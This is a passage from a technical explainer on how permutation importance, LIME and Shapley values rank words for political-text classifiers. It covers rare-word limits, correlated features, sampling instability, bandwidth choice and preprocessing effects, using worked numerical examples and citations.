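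### A word can decide predictions and score zero

Permutation importance measures how much a word helps the classifier predict correctly, while LIME and Shapley values measure how much the word changes the classifier's output. A word can score high on one measure and zero on the other.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test documents contain "tax", and that half of these are left-wing and half right-wing. The classifier labels every document with "tax" right-wing, so it is correct on 50 percent of them. The other 900 documents are also evenly split, and the classifier uses other words to label 90 percent of them correctly. Shuffling removes "tax" from about 90 documents and adds it to about 90 others. If the other words work equally well in all documents, accuracy rises from 50 to 90 percent in the first group and falls from 90 to 50 percent in the second. These changes cancel out, so "tax" gets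 an importance of zero, although it determines the prediction in every document that contains it. LIME would rank "tax" at or near the top for any document that contains it and whose other words favor a left-wing label.

Since the score has no class direction, a ranking by permutation importance also mixes words of the left and the right in one list.

A per-document version exists for random forests. Lecture slides from CUSO, an association of Swiss universities, define it using only the trees that did not train on the case being explained. It is the share of those trees that misclassify the case after the shuffle, minus the share that misclassify it without the shuffle. In the slides' example, 10 percent of the trees misclassify one case before any shuffling, 11 percent after shuffling the first variable and 35 percent after shuffling the last. This is a local explanation, but unlike LIME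 it requires the true label.

Because the number reflects the classifier's performance, it depends on how good the classifier is and which documents the researcher uses. The scikit-learn documentation warns that a feature with low importance in a bad model could be very important in a good one. It adds that features that matter on the training data but not on held-out data may be causing the model to overfit, or learn quirks of the training set.

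### The limit on rare words

A word found in 20 of 1,000 test documents has 20 non-zero values in its column. Shuffling the column removes the word from at most 20 documents and adds it to at most 20 others. At least 960 documents stay the same, so at most 40 predictions can change, and accuracy can fall by at most 0.04, however decisive the word is.

A word's importance can be at most twice the share of documents that contain it, whatever the size of the test set. One reading of da Silva and Paraboni's table implies an importance of 6.02 percentage points for "window", so the word would have to occur in at least 3 percent of the test articles.

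Real words rarely get near the limit. Suppose there are 500 left-wing and 500 right-wing documents, and all 20 that contain the word are right-wing. Suppose also that the classifier labels every document correctly, but labels a document left-wing unless it contains this word or others like it. The 20 documents that lose the word may all be misclassified, but about half of those that gain it are right-wing, and an extra right-wing word doesn't change their label. The expected fall in accuracy is therefore about 0.03 at most. In a news article with several hundred different words, the rest of the text usually supports the same label, so most predictions don't change.

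If losing the word spoils a correct prediction in one document out of ten, losing it from 20 documents causes two errors on average and lowers accuracy by 0.002. Among thousands of words that are all this useful and each occur in 20 test documents, chance alone would give about 12 percent of the words no errors and about 13 percent four or more, leaving aside the documents that gain a word. A ranking would put the second group well above the first, although the classifier relies on all the words equally. Many political terms are rarer still. A name that occurs in three test documents can change six predictions at most. Often it will change none, and it then ties at exactly zero with a large part of the vocabulary.

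More shuffles remove only part of this noise. Each shuffle picks different documents to gain the word, and averaging evens that out. But nearly the same 20 documents lose it every time, so their errors depend on which texts happened to be in the test set. Fisher and colleagues eliminate the randomness of shuffling by averaging over every possible pair of different documents, with one supplying the word's value and the other supplying everything else. For a word recorded only as present or absent, this takes just two runs per document, one with the word and one without. The result still depends on the test sample. Scikit-learn's example code prints a feature only if its average fall is more than twice the standard deviation across shuffles, which doesn't account for variation between test samples either.

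A finer score breaks many of the ties. According to the SAS software manual *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Adele Cutler withdrew the error rate as the measure in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They recommended the margin, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. If losing a word lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.85 in a two-class problem, the label and therefore the accuracy stay the same, but the margin drops from 0.90 to 0.70. The drop in margin is still averaged over all documents, though, and at least 960 of the 1,000 contribute nothing.

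Changing the score can also change the list. In an example from scikit-learn's guide, a filter keeps four features of a medical dataset when they are ranked by either of two scores, but three when they are ranked by a third. According to the guide, larger differences are likely when one class is much bigger than the other, as in a collection with few hyperpartisan articles.

Someone who uses the scores to select words can run into the limit without noticing. An example in the ELI5 documentation keeps only features whose shuffling lowers accuracy by at least 0.05. Applied to a bag of words, this rule would discard every word that occurs in fewer than 2.5 percent of the documents, regardless of how the word affects the classifier. The same page recommends the method for data in which the number of columns "is not huge". With 10,000 words, five shuffles per word and 1,000 documents, a simple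 program makes 50 million predictions.

### Words that occur together

Shuffling "migrants" across documents while "illegal" stays in place lets the classifier use "illegal" as a substitute. It also creates documents that contain "illegal" but not "migrants", and puts "migrants" into others, such as an article about school meals.

Consider 1,000 test documents, 500 from each side. "Illegal" and "migrants" appear together in 100 right-wing documents and nowhere else. The classifier needs this pair of words to recognise those 100, and it gets all the others right from their other words. Three rules would do this equally well: call a document right-wing if it has either word, if it has both, or if it has "illegal". On average, shuffling lowers accuracy by these amounts:

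| Rule | Shuffle "illegal" | Shuffle "migrants" | Shuffle both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Both words | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| "illegal" only | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |

When the program shuffles "migrants", about 90 of the 100 documents lose it and about 90 others gain it, 50 of them left-wing. The first rule still classifies the documents that lose "migrants" correctly because they contain "illegal", but it misclassifies the 50 left-wing documents that gain it. The second rule misclassifies the 90 or so documents that lose the word and still correctly classifies those that gain it. The third rule ignores "migrants", so shuffling the word doesn't change its predictions.

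All three rules classify all 1,000 original documents correctly. The differences in the table come entirely from documents that contain one word of the pair without the other, which shuffling creates and the original collection lacks. Perfect correlation between the two words does not reduce the scores to zero. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes this point in general form.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, argue against shuffling because it makes a model extrapolate, which means predicting for inputs unlike any in the training data. They simulated two strongly correlated features with an outcome that depends only on the first. Shuffling moves many cases into regions with little or no data, where a random forest has to average over the nearest training cases. Some of its trees choose those cases by the first feature and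 some by the second, so the second appears more important than it is. The predictions of 100 neural networks trained in the same way varied widely far from the data, and such fluctuations also raise the measured importance.

The objection has less force for a linear model, because its coefficients determine its predictions away from the data. For a linear regression scored by squared error, Hooker and colleagues show that a feature's expected importance is twice its squared coefficient times its total squared deviation from its mean, whatever its correlation with other features. If a word counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, that total is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of documents that contain the word. A rare word therefore needs a larger coefficient to get the same score as a word in half the documents, about 3.6 times as large if it appears in 2 percent of them.

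The literature seems to disagree about the direction of the error. According to scikit-learn and ELI5, correlated features can all score too low. *TRIP* (2025), which offers a statistical test for the extrapolation problem, finds that they score too high in simulations. Both can be true of the same scores, depending on what the scores are compared with. Under the first two rules in the table, each word scores below the 0.14 that the pair is worth, but above zero, which is what the word adds once the other is known.

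### Remedies and their costs

Conditional permutation shuffles a word only among documents that are alike in their other words. In the example, "migrants" would move only among the 100 documents that contain "illegal", which all have "migrants" already, so nothing changes. This creates no impossible documents, but both words score zero under all three rules, and a reader could conclude that the classifier uses neither. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) raises this objection for correlated variables in general.

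It is also hard to carry out on text. Fisher and colleagues, who define a conditional form of model reliance, note that matched pairs may be rare, and two news articles almost never agree on every word but one. Researchers have proposed several ways around this:

- **Match on fewer words.** *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for the R language, includes "relative feature importance", where the user chooses which features to hold fixed. A researcher could shuffle "migrants" only among documents with the same value for "illegal", but has to know which words belong on the list.
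- **Predict the word from the others.** *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes fitting a regression for the feature and drawing new values from its prediction errors. This suits continuous measurements. With words it can produce a document that contains "migrants" 0.7 times.
- **Construct artificial columns.** Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose, among other methods, knockoffs, which are artificial copies that keep a feature's relation to the other features. Theirs use a transformation to the bell curve. A column of word counts that is 98 percent zeros is about as far from a bell curve as data can be. (Rudin, who helped to introduce model reliance, is also an author of this paper.)

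Another remedy is to shuffle related words as a block, moving their values together between documents. The last column of the table does this, and it gives 0.14 under every rule. Grouping also avoids the rare-word limit. If 400 of 1,000 documents contain at least one immigration term, up to 800 predictions can change. However, someone has to choose the groups, and the result doesn't divide the importance among the words in a group. The method can also still produce odd documents, such as an article about school meals that contains a block of immigration words.

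The third option is to refit the classifier without the word and compare the two scores. This creates no odd documents, but each word needs a new round of training. Fisher and colleagues call the result "algorithm reliance", since it doesn't measure either model's own reliance on the word. Dropping "migrants" in the example would not worsen the score, as the new classifier could use "illegal". Conditional permutation gives the same answer because, as *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* notes, the two methods estimate the same quantity.

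Hooker and colleagues prefer these more computationally intensive measures. In their simulations, conditional shuffling and three forms of retraining ordered the features in the same way for random forests, neural networks and linear models. Hooker and colleagues also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Ordinary shuffling and a version that retrains the model after the shuffle gave most features similar ranks, but temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling and quite unimportant after retraining. This is a good reason to distrust ordinary shuffling as a guide to which features a new model needs. It is a weaker objection to using shuffling to find out what an existing classifier uses, because one model may well use temperature even if another could do without it.

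### Where shuffling works well

Shuffling suits Breiman's voting data because there are only 16 columns and each vote divides the members into sizeable groups. The nearest equivalent in text is a short list of frequent words, or a group of words chosen in advance, such as all party names or all immigration terms.

Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 documents, shuffling the immigration terms makes 80 correct predictions wrong and 20 wrong predictions correct. Accuracy falls by 0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.02 from the choice of test documents, so the classifier clearly benefits from those words. If shuffling a single rare term makes three correct predictions wrong and one wrong prediction correct, accuracy falls by 0.002, with a margin of about 0.004, so the classifier may not benefit from that term at all.

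The test is especially useful for checking suspected shortcuts. If a researcher suspects that a classifier identifies publishers by agency names and cities, shuffling all those names together across the test documents shows how much accuracy depends on them, without retraining. The test works as described only for classifiers whose input is a table of words. A transformer such as BERT processes words in order, so moving "migrants" into another article would also require choosing where in the text to put it.

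## Why does the ranking change when the explanation is run again?

An article with 300 different words allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations of deletions, and LIME tries 5,000 of them. A second run on the same article and classifier draws a different 5,000, fits a slightly different surrogate, and may rank the words differently. Kernel SHAP's rankings can change in the same way.

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's problems and proposed solutions, counts repeated runs among the causes of unstable explanations, along with small changes to the input or the model. Someone who sees two different lists cannot tell which cause is responsible. Holding the document and the classifier fixed leaves only the random deletions. (Retraining the classifier is a separate cause, which *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) studies with an explanation method that involves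 no chance.)

### Words with close weights

The word weights change between runs because LIME's linear surrogate doesn't match the classifier on some of the shortened texts. Each run draws a different mix of texts, so the surrogate's errors affect the weights slightly differently. If the classifier just added up a separate effect for each word, the surrogate would match it on every shortened text, and it would make almost no difference which texts LIME drew.

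Take two words in a long article, "border" and "tax". A shortened text that has both words, or neither, gives no direct information about which of the two matters more. About a third of LIME's samples have one without the other, which makes roughly 833 texts with only "border" and 833 with only "tax". If the surrogate typically misses the classifier's output by σ, the difference between the two weights has a standard error of about σ × √(2/833), or 0.049σ. (The standard error is the typical distance between the result of one run and the average over many runs.) LIME's sample weights make this a little worse because they reduce the influence of heavily cut texts. At the default bandwidth, the standard error for n samples is about

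4σ / √n

The formula treats the surrogate's errors as random noise of the same size in every text, which is only roughly true. For σ = 0.1 and 5,000 samples it gives 0.0057, with these consequences:

| Gap between the expected weights | Chance that a run reverses the two words | Chance that two runs disagree | Samples needed for the right order in 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1,100 |
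| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 4,400 |
| 0.005 | 19% | 31% | 18,000 |
| 0.001 | 43% | 49% | 440,000 |

Halving the gap between two words' importance scores quadruples the number of samples needed to rank them equally reliably. When the scores differ by only 0.001, a single run puts the two words in the right order only slightly more than half the time.

Published lists often have gaps this small. Sajad U P (2025), in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, used LIME with 1,000 samples to explain why a classifier flagged a short email. The weights included 0.0172 for "confirm", 0.0166 for "result" and 0.0159 for "minutes". If the expected weights of "confirm" and "minutes" are 0.0013 apart, runs will rank the two words correctly 95 percent of the time only if σ is below about 0.006. The surrogate's prediction would then have to be within about half a percentage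 point of the classifier's on a typical shortened email.

### Long documents and short lists

Weights tend to be smaller in longer documents, but the standard error hardly changes. Suppose an article's words together raise the classifier's output by 0.45. If 30 different words share this increase, the average weight is 0.015, well above the standard error of 0.0057. If 300 words share it, the average is 0.0015, about a quarter of the standard error. A few words with large weights may still stand out, but most of the others are in nearly random order.

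A long document also has more words that can reach the top by chance. In the same example, the standard error of a single word's weight is about 0.004. Among 290 words with no effect, the largest weight, positive or negative, will typically be about 0.012 in size, and it will belong to a different word in each run. That word can easily outrank one with a real but smaller effect.

Publishing only the top few words makes small changes look large. If the tenth word has a weight of 0.0121 and the eleventh 0.0120, the next run may well reverse them. Someone reading the full table would barely notice, but in a ten-word list the eleventh word would replace the tenth.

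In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a medical dataset with 30 features, drawing 1,000 samples and keeping five features each time. Only three features appeared in all 100 runs. They attribute part of this instability to the lasso, the regression that chose the features, because it tends to select irrelevant features early.

### How similar are two lists?

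Suppose that one run returns "border, illegal, migrants, tax, police" and the next returns "illegal, border, migrants, tax, police". Three common measures of agreement work as follows:

- Jaccard overlap divides the number of words that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. All five words are in both, so the result is 5/5 = 1.
- Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of words. It subtracts the number of pairs in opposite order from the number in the same order, then divides by the total. Nine of the ten pairs keep their order, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.
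- Rank-biased overlap (RBO) looks at the first word, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. At each depth it takes the share of words the lists have in common, and it averages these shares with weights 1, p, p² and so on. Here the shares are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. With p = 0.8, and the weights rescaled to add up to 1, RBO is 0.70.

Other small changes to the first list give a different pattern:

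| Change | Jaccard | Kendall's tau | RBO (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two words swap places | 1 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Last two words swap places | 1 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| "Wages" replaces "police" in last place | 0.67 | 1 (four shared words only) | 0.98 |

Jaccard overlap doesn't depend on word order, and it falls sharply when a word is replaced. Kendall's tau changes by the same amount whether a swap is at the top or the bottom, and in its usual form it needs two lists of the same words. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) uses RBO because it avoids these problems. But RBO's value depends on the researcher's choice of p. At p = 0.5, the swap of the first two words scores 0.48 instead of 0.70, so "80 percent similar" means little without p. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which applies LIME to scanned pages, instead averages Spearman's rank correlation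 over all pairs of runs.

The depth at which a list ends matters as well. In the medical example, Zhou and colleagues repeated LIME 20 times and calculated the average Jaccard overlap for the top feature alone, the top two, and so on up to five:

| Length of list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Jaccard overlap | 0.61 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Two runs produced the same top feature 61 percent of the time, but the top two were always the same pair. By this measure, LIME was perfectly stable for the top three features but not for the top five. For a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 values per patient, the overlap of the top five was only 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. An overlap of 0.25 means that two lists of five share two features.

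### Repeated runs on real texts

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on individual documents from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of internet discussion posts. Because they kept the classifier and the document the same, any difference between runs came from LIME's sampling. One classifier separated electronics posts from cryptography posts with 92 percent accuracy. For one of its documents, LIME chose the same three words, "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", in all 100 runs.

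For a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 91 percent accuracy, each run of the explanation kept six words. This time the chosen words could differ between runs, and many of those chosen most often were uninformative. The noise therefore depends heavily on the document and the length of the list, so one stable example is weak evidence that explanations are stable across a whole corpus.

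Zhang and colleagues considered the three cryptography words relevant and thought they made the classifier look credible. This is too generous, since Netcom was an internet provider and Sternlight was the surname of someone who posted in the group. The stable list suggests that the classifier was partly detecting an author.

Burger and colleagues varied the number of samples and compared each explanation with the one LIME gave for the same document at 5,000 samples. The mean similarity, measured by RBO, was 82.0, 84.0 and 71.5 percent on three datasets. An explanation from 1,000 samples is noisier than one from 5,000, but it also comes from different random deletions, so some of the difference would remain if both had used 5,000. The figures therefore don't measure how much an explanation changes when someone repeats a run with the same settings.

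In the first version of the paper, Burger and colleagues also changed the seed. They took an arbitrary document from each of two datasets, compared explanations from 1,000 to 10,000 samples with the 5,000-sample one, and repeated this with a second seed. Mean similarity ranged from 67 percent, for BERT on a film review, to 82 percent, for a simpler neural network on a text from the other dataset. This is weak evidence about the seed, because they used only two seeds and one document per dataset, and the averages combine the seed's effect with that of the sample count. They concluded in the first version that LIME has "inherent stability" but called it "inherently unstable" in the final one, although the similarities were much the same in both. They acknowledged in the first version that the threshold for stability is a matter of personal judgment.

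The final version also contains a cleaner measurement. As a baseline for another experiment, Burger and colleagues reran LIME on unchanged documents and recorded how many of the top words stayed in the list:

| Texts | Average length in tokens | LIME samples | Words kept | Share still listed after a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 | 4,500 | 5 | 82–83% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 | 2,500 | 3 | 76–88% |
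| Sentences tested for gender bias | 11 | 1,500 | 2 | 87–93% |

The ranges cover the classifiers BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and RoBERTa (a later model of the same type). For film reviews, a rerun replaced a little less than one word in five on average. The order of the words changed more than the selection, with an average rank correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 between the two top-five lists. Rankings were most stable for the shortest texts, even though these had the fewest samples. This fits the argument about length, but the shortest texts also had the shortest lists. Burger and colleagues used ELI5's TextExplainer, so the exact figures may not apply to the lime package.

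In their main experiment, replacing a few words with close synonyms could change an explanation much more than rerunning it did, even when the classifier's label stayed the same.

### Does LIME settle down with enough samples?

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that it does. As the number of samples grows, LIME's weights approach a fixed list, the expected weights, which depends only on the classifier, the document and LIME's settings. Their theorem also gives a number of samples that is sufficient. All the weights together will be within a distance ε of the expected ones, with probability at least 1 − η, if n is at least a constant times

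max{ M² d⁹ e^(10/ν²), M d⁵ e^(5/ν²) } × ln(8d/η) / ε²

Here d is the number of different words in the document, ν is the bandwidth, and M is the largest value the classifier's output can take, which is 1 for a probability. Halving ε quadruples the required number, as in the standard-error formula. Doubling d multiplies the required number by more than 500, and going from 30 different words to 300 multiplies it by more than a billion.

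At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the exponential term alone is about 10⁶⁹, so nobody could draw enough samples to meet the condition. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and LIME usually needs far fewer samples. Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments came close to the expected weights with 5,000 samples and a document of a few dozen words. The theorem establishes that the rankings have a fixed list to converge to, but it gives no useful guarantee for a news article at the default settings. A researcher has to measure the noise in that case by repeating the run.

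### The bandwidth

The expected weights themselves change with the bandwidth, ν, which sets how much influence texts with many words removed have on the explanation. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's documents, the word "came" has a negative weight when ν is about 0.1 and a positive one when ν is above 0.2. Taking more samples cannot show which sign is right, because the weight converges to a different value at each bandwidth.

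The three-word document "illegal migrants border" shows how this can happen. Suppose that "border" adds 0.08 to the output wherever it appears, and that "illegal" and "migrants" add 0.3 when both are present, as before. With unlimited samples, LIME gives "border" a weight of about +0.03 at ν = 0.25 and −0.02 at ν = 0.1. At the smaller bandwidth, the three texts with only one word missing have almost all the influence, and these push the weight of "border" down.

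Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose ν, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in artificial numerical data whose important features differed from region to region. When explaining one point, LIME identified features that mattered across the whole dataset at its default radius, but identified the three that mattered locally when the radius was one tenth as large. The two radii define different neighbourhoods, so neither result is simply an error.

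A narrow bandwidth also increases sampling noise because fewer texts have much influence. For the same σ, the factor of 4 in the standard-error formula becomes almost 7 at ν = 0.1. But a linear surrogate usually fits a small neighbourhood better, which reduces σ. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) found that on their numerical data a wider bandwidth made explanations steadier but lowered R², the surrogate's fit score. With their method, the user sets a minimum fit, such as an R² of 0.9, and the algorithm searches for the widest bandwidth that achieves it.

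OptiLIME has the user choose a fit score instead of a bandwidth. The choice is still arbitrary, but a fit score is easier to interpret. Zhou and colleagues point out that OptiLIME does not reduce the noise at a given bandwidth. It can also choose a different bandwidth for each document, which makes weights from different documents harder to compare.

At very narrow bandwidths, nearly all sample weights are tiny, so the penalty in LIME's regression outweighs the data and pulls the coefficients towards zero. Visani and colleagues recommend dropping the penalty, since the surrogate learns from outputs with no measurement noise. *GLIME* (2023) instead changes the sampling so that most samples are close to the original and none needs a tiny weight. One version converges to the same coefficients as LIME with far fewer samples. There is less to gain for text at the default bandwidth, because most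 sample weights are not tiny.

### Steadier lists

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples. Averaging ten runs of 5,000 samples is about as precise as a single run of 50,000, and it also shows how much each weight varies between runs. Either way, the classifier has to run 50,000 times for every document. *PLEX* avoids this by training a small network to predict the scores that LIME or SHAP would give. New explanations then need no random deletions, but the network learned from scores that contained the noise those deletions cause.

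Fixing the random seed is easy, but it hides the variation between runs without reducing it. Sajad U P fixed the seed at 42, so anyone who repeats the analysis exactly should find "confirm" ranked above "minutes" again. Getting the same order again would not be evidence that the order is right.

S-LIME, the method proposed by Zhou and colleagues, decides how many samples it needs as it goes along. It adds features to the surrogate one at a time. At each step it compares the two best candidates, using their correlations with the part of the output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain, and accepts the leader only if

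c₁ − c₂ > Z × √(2v/n)

Here c₁ and c₂ measure the two correlations, v is the variance of their difference for a single sample, and Z is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. The factor of 2 accounts for noise in both the present run and a future one. If the lead is too small, the program estimates how many samples would be enough. For example, if the lead among 1,000 samples corresponds to a Z of only 0.8, the program starts again with 1,000 × (1.645/0.8)² ≈ 4,200 samples.

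In the medical example, this raised the average Jaccard overlap to 1.0 for lists of up to four features and to 0.85 for five. In the two sepsis cases, with a cap of 100,000 samples, the overlap of the top five features rose from 0.26 to 1.0 in one case and from 0.18 to 0.78 in the other. None of these tests used text.

S-LIME cannot separate words that are exactly tied, and the cap stops it from sampling indefinitely. Such ties occur naturally in text. In the original three-word document, "illegal" and "migrants" have identical expected weights, so no number of samples will establish which comes first, and the only accurate way to report them is as a tie.

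Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, measure the noise with two scores from repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of features that two lists have in common. If two five-word lists share four words, it is 80 percent, while their Jaccard overlap is 67 percent. The Coefficients Stability Index measures whether a feature's weights agree across runs, given their confidence intervals. Explanations can score well on the first index and badly on the second if the same words appear in every run but with very different weights. Low scores warn of instability, but the researcher still has to decide what to do about it.

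BayesLIME, which Dylan Slack and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives each weight an uncertainty interval. If the intervals of "border" and "tax" overlap widely, readers can see that their order is unsettled, which a ranking alone would not show. But the intervals apply to one choice of bandwidth, so they would not show that the weight of "came" changes sign at another.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test the ranking directly, for both LIME and Shapley values. Their procedure checks whether the first feature reliably ranks above all the others, then whether the second reliably ranks above those below it, and so on until a check fails. A researcher could then publish only the ranks that passed. In their experiments with Shapley values, more than a quarter of the inputs failed the first check, so even the top feature was uncertain.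 They also warn that repeating an ordinary significance test as samples accumulate until it succeeds raises the chance of a false positive, and they provide a version of the test that corrects for this.

All these methods still perturb the text by deleting words. *LIME-LLM* instead uses fluent rewrites, which are meant to make explanations more stable as well as more faithful. But the rewrites can add a new source of variation if the language model doesn't always write the same text.

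### Classifiers that change their answers

The classifier discussed so far always gives the same output for the same text. Large language models often don't, because they choose each token at random from a probability distribution. There are few measurements of LIME's run-to-run noise on current language models, but the standard-error formula gives a rough idea of its size.

A researcher might ask a language model whether each shortened text is left-wing or right-wing and record only the answer, as 0 or 1. If the model gives its usual answer 80 percent of the time, its answers have a variance of 0.16. A surrogate that typically misses by 0.1 adds only 0.01. The standard error is then about four times as large as for a classifier that returns a fixed probability, and reducing it to the same level takes 17 times as many queries, or 85,000 instead of 5,000 for one document. Using the model's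 probabilities for the two answers, where the provider makes them available, avoids most of the added variance.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) analyses a further problem, which affects Shapley values. These values and the base value normally add up to the prediction, because the calculation adds and subtracts the output for every partly deleted text, and these outputs cancel out. If the program queries the model afresh each time, the same partly deleted text can give two different outputs, so the terms no longer cancel and the values are not guaranteed to add up to the prediction. A word that makes no difference is also no longer guaranteed a value of zero, because with random outputs the measured changes are unlikely to all be exactly zero.

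Naudot and colleagues restore the guarantee by storing the first output for each combination and reusing it whenever that combination comes up. The values then add up correctly, but they describe only one set of random outputs. Like fixing a seed, storing the outputs makes the calculation consistent but doesn't show how much the values would change with new outputs.

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) measure how much a model's answers vary at random and compare a word's effect with that variation. Their program collects many answers to the original prompt, replaces one word with a close neighbour in meaning, and collects many answers to the new prompt. It then checks whether the two groups of answers differ more than answers to the same prompt do. If they don't, the word's apparent effect may be due to chance.

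In one of their illustrations, a model's legal advice changed with a person's name, which should have been irrelevant. The method gives each word an effect size and a p-value, but neither is comparable to a LIME weight, because the method replaces words with similar ones, while LIME deletes them. If a classifier responds equally to "migrants" and "immigrants", swapping one for the other may show no effect, even though deleting the word would change the answer.

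## How do text preparation and averaging over documents change the ranking?

Even with enough samples to make the noise negligible, a researcher can get several different word lists from the same articles. Some differences come from how the texts are prepared before training. A classifier trained on lower-cased text is a different model from one trained on raw text, so their lists can differ and each can be correct for its own model. The explainer's settings and the rule for combining weights from thousands of documents into one list can also change the result, but they affect only the description of the classifier, not the classifier itself.

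### Preparing the texts

Lower-casing turns "US" into "us" and "Labour" into "labour", so a bag-of-words model gives both spellings one coefficient. If "Labour" occurs mostly in right-wing attacks on the party and "labour" mostly in left-wing articles about work, the two tendencies can cancel, and the merged word may drop out of a list that would have included both spellings.

Lemmatising replaces each word with its dictionary form. It merges "migrants" with "migrant", which few people would object to, but also "rights" with "right", so "human rights" and "the far right" contribute to the same feature. Merging also raises a word's maximum permutation importance, which is twice the share of documents that contain it. If "migrant" and "migrants" each occur in 3 percent of documents but never in the same document, neither can score above 0.06, while the merged word can reach 0.12.

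*Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* used lemmatised texts for its TF-IDF classifiers but raw text for Longformer, a transformer for long documents. So Longformer's five-word LIME list for a precedent about interest on court-ordered payments includes two forms of the same word. "Juros" (interest) ranked first, appearing among the top five words in 53.5 percent of the documents, compared with 41.8 percent for "precatório" (court order) and 18.9 percent for its plural, "precatórios". If the two forms had been counted as one word, their combined share would have been between 41.8 and 60.7 percent, depending on how often both made the top five in the same document, so "court order" might have ranked first.

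Researchers often remove stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of", before training. Many stop-word lists also include "not" and "against". After removal, "not a socialist" and "a socialist" both become "socialist", and "against abortion" and "for abortion" both become "abortion". The classifier has to treat the two phrases in each pair alike, so no explanation of its predictions can show a difference between them.

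Removing stop words from the finished list has a different effect, because the classifier has still read them. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) ranked words for a classifier that separates spam from genuine reviews of toys. One of their lists for genuine reviews begins with "not" and "but", while a version without stop words begins with "small", "broke" and "disappointed". A reader who sees only the second list cannot tell that "not" ranked first.

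Frequency cut-offs remove rare words, very common words or both. Requiring a word to occur in at least five documents removes many local candidates' names, and an upper limit can remove "government" from a collection of political news. Some models keep rare words but merge them. One neural network in the Brazilian study had separate entries for the 10,000 most common terms and 1,000 shared entries for all the others. If two rare surnames share an entry, the model cannot distinguish them, but LIME would still list whichever surname was in the document.

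A classifier can also treat "illegal migrant" as two features or add the pair as a third. Suppose that the two words always occur together and add 1.2 to the log odds in total, whether or not the pair has its own feature. A ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, splits this effect equally among identical features. "Illegal" and "migrant" therefore get 0.6 each without the pair, and all three features get 0.4 with it. A word like "tax" with a coefficient of 0.5 is third in the first list and first in the second, although both classifiers give every document the same score. A bag of single words also splits the party name "Liberal Democrats" into "liberal" and "democrats", and the feature for "liberal" then also counts the word in articles about liberal judges.

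Truncation cuts off the end of a long text. Da Silva and Paraboni's BERT classifiers used only the first 300 tokens, so nothing later in an article could affect the result. How much text a token limit removes depends on the other preparation steps. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, only 0.8 percent of the Brazilian documents were too long after lemmatising and stop-word removal. For Longformer, 6 percent were too long, because its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, breaks long or rare words into two or three pieces.

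When a classifier truncates long articles, LIME can give weight to words that played no part in the original prediction. For example, a classifier may read only the first 300 words of a 600-word article. LIME's samples omit about half the words on average, so much of the article's second half moves into the part that the classifier reads, and words from that half can get a weight. Truncating the article before running LIME avoids this problem.

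### How much do these steps matter together?

Seven yes-or-no decisions about text preparation allow 128 versions of a corpus. Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, found that such decisions have "profound effects" on results from political texts. They argue that political theory is usually too vague to settle which words to keep. Their software, preText, estimates how sensitive the findings from a given corpus are to these decisions. *The Nuts and Bolts of Party Congress Research* examines similar decisions for models that place political texts on a scale, and adds that differences between languages make it harder to formulate a best practice.

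Denny and Spirling studied unsupervised methods, which look for patterns in unlabelled texts. They warn that advice from supervised work, where a model learns from labelled examples, may not suit these methods, and vice versa. A researcher who trains a classifier can at least compare ways of preparing the text by the classifier's accuracy on new documents, which is impossible without labels.

But different ways of preparing the text often produce equally accurate classifiers, so accuracy alone can't determine which word list to prefer. *Exploring the Relationship Between Algorithm Performance, Vocabulary, and Run-Time in Text Classification* (2021) compared preparation methods on four models and two datasets. Some methods shortened run-time with no loss of accuracy, and some combinations improved accuracy while cutting run-time by 15 percent. Researchers can train a classifier on each version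 of the text and report which words rank near the top in all of them.

### Settings inside the explainer

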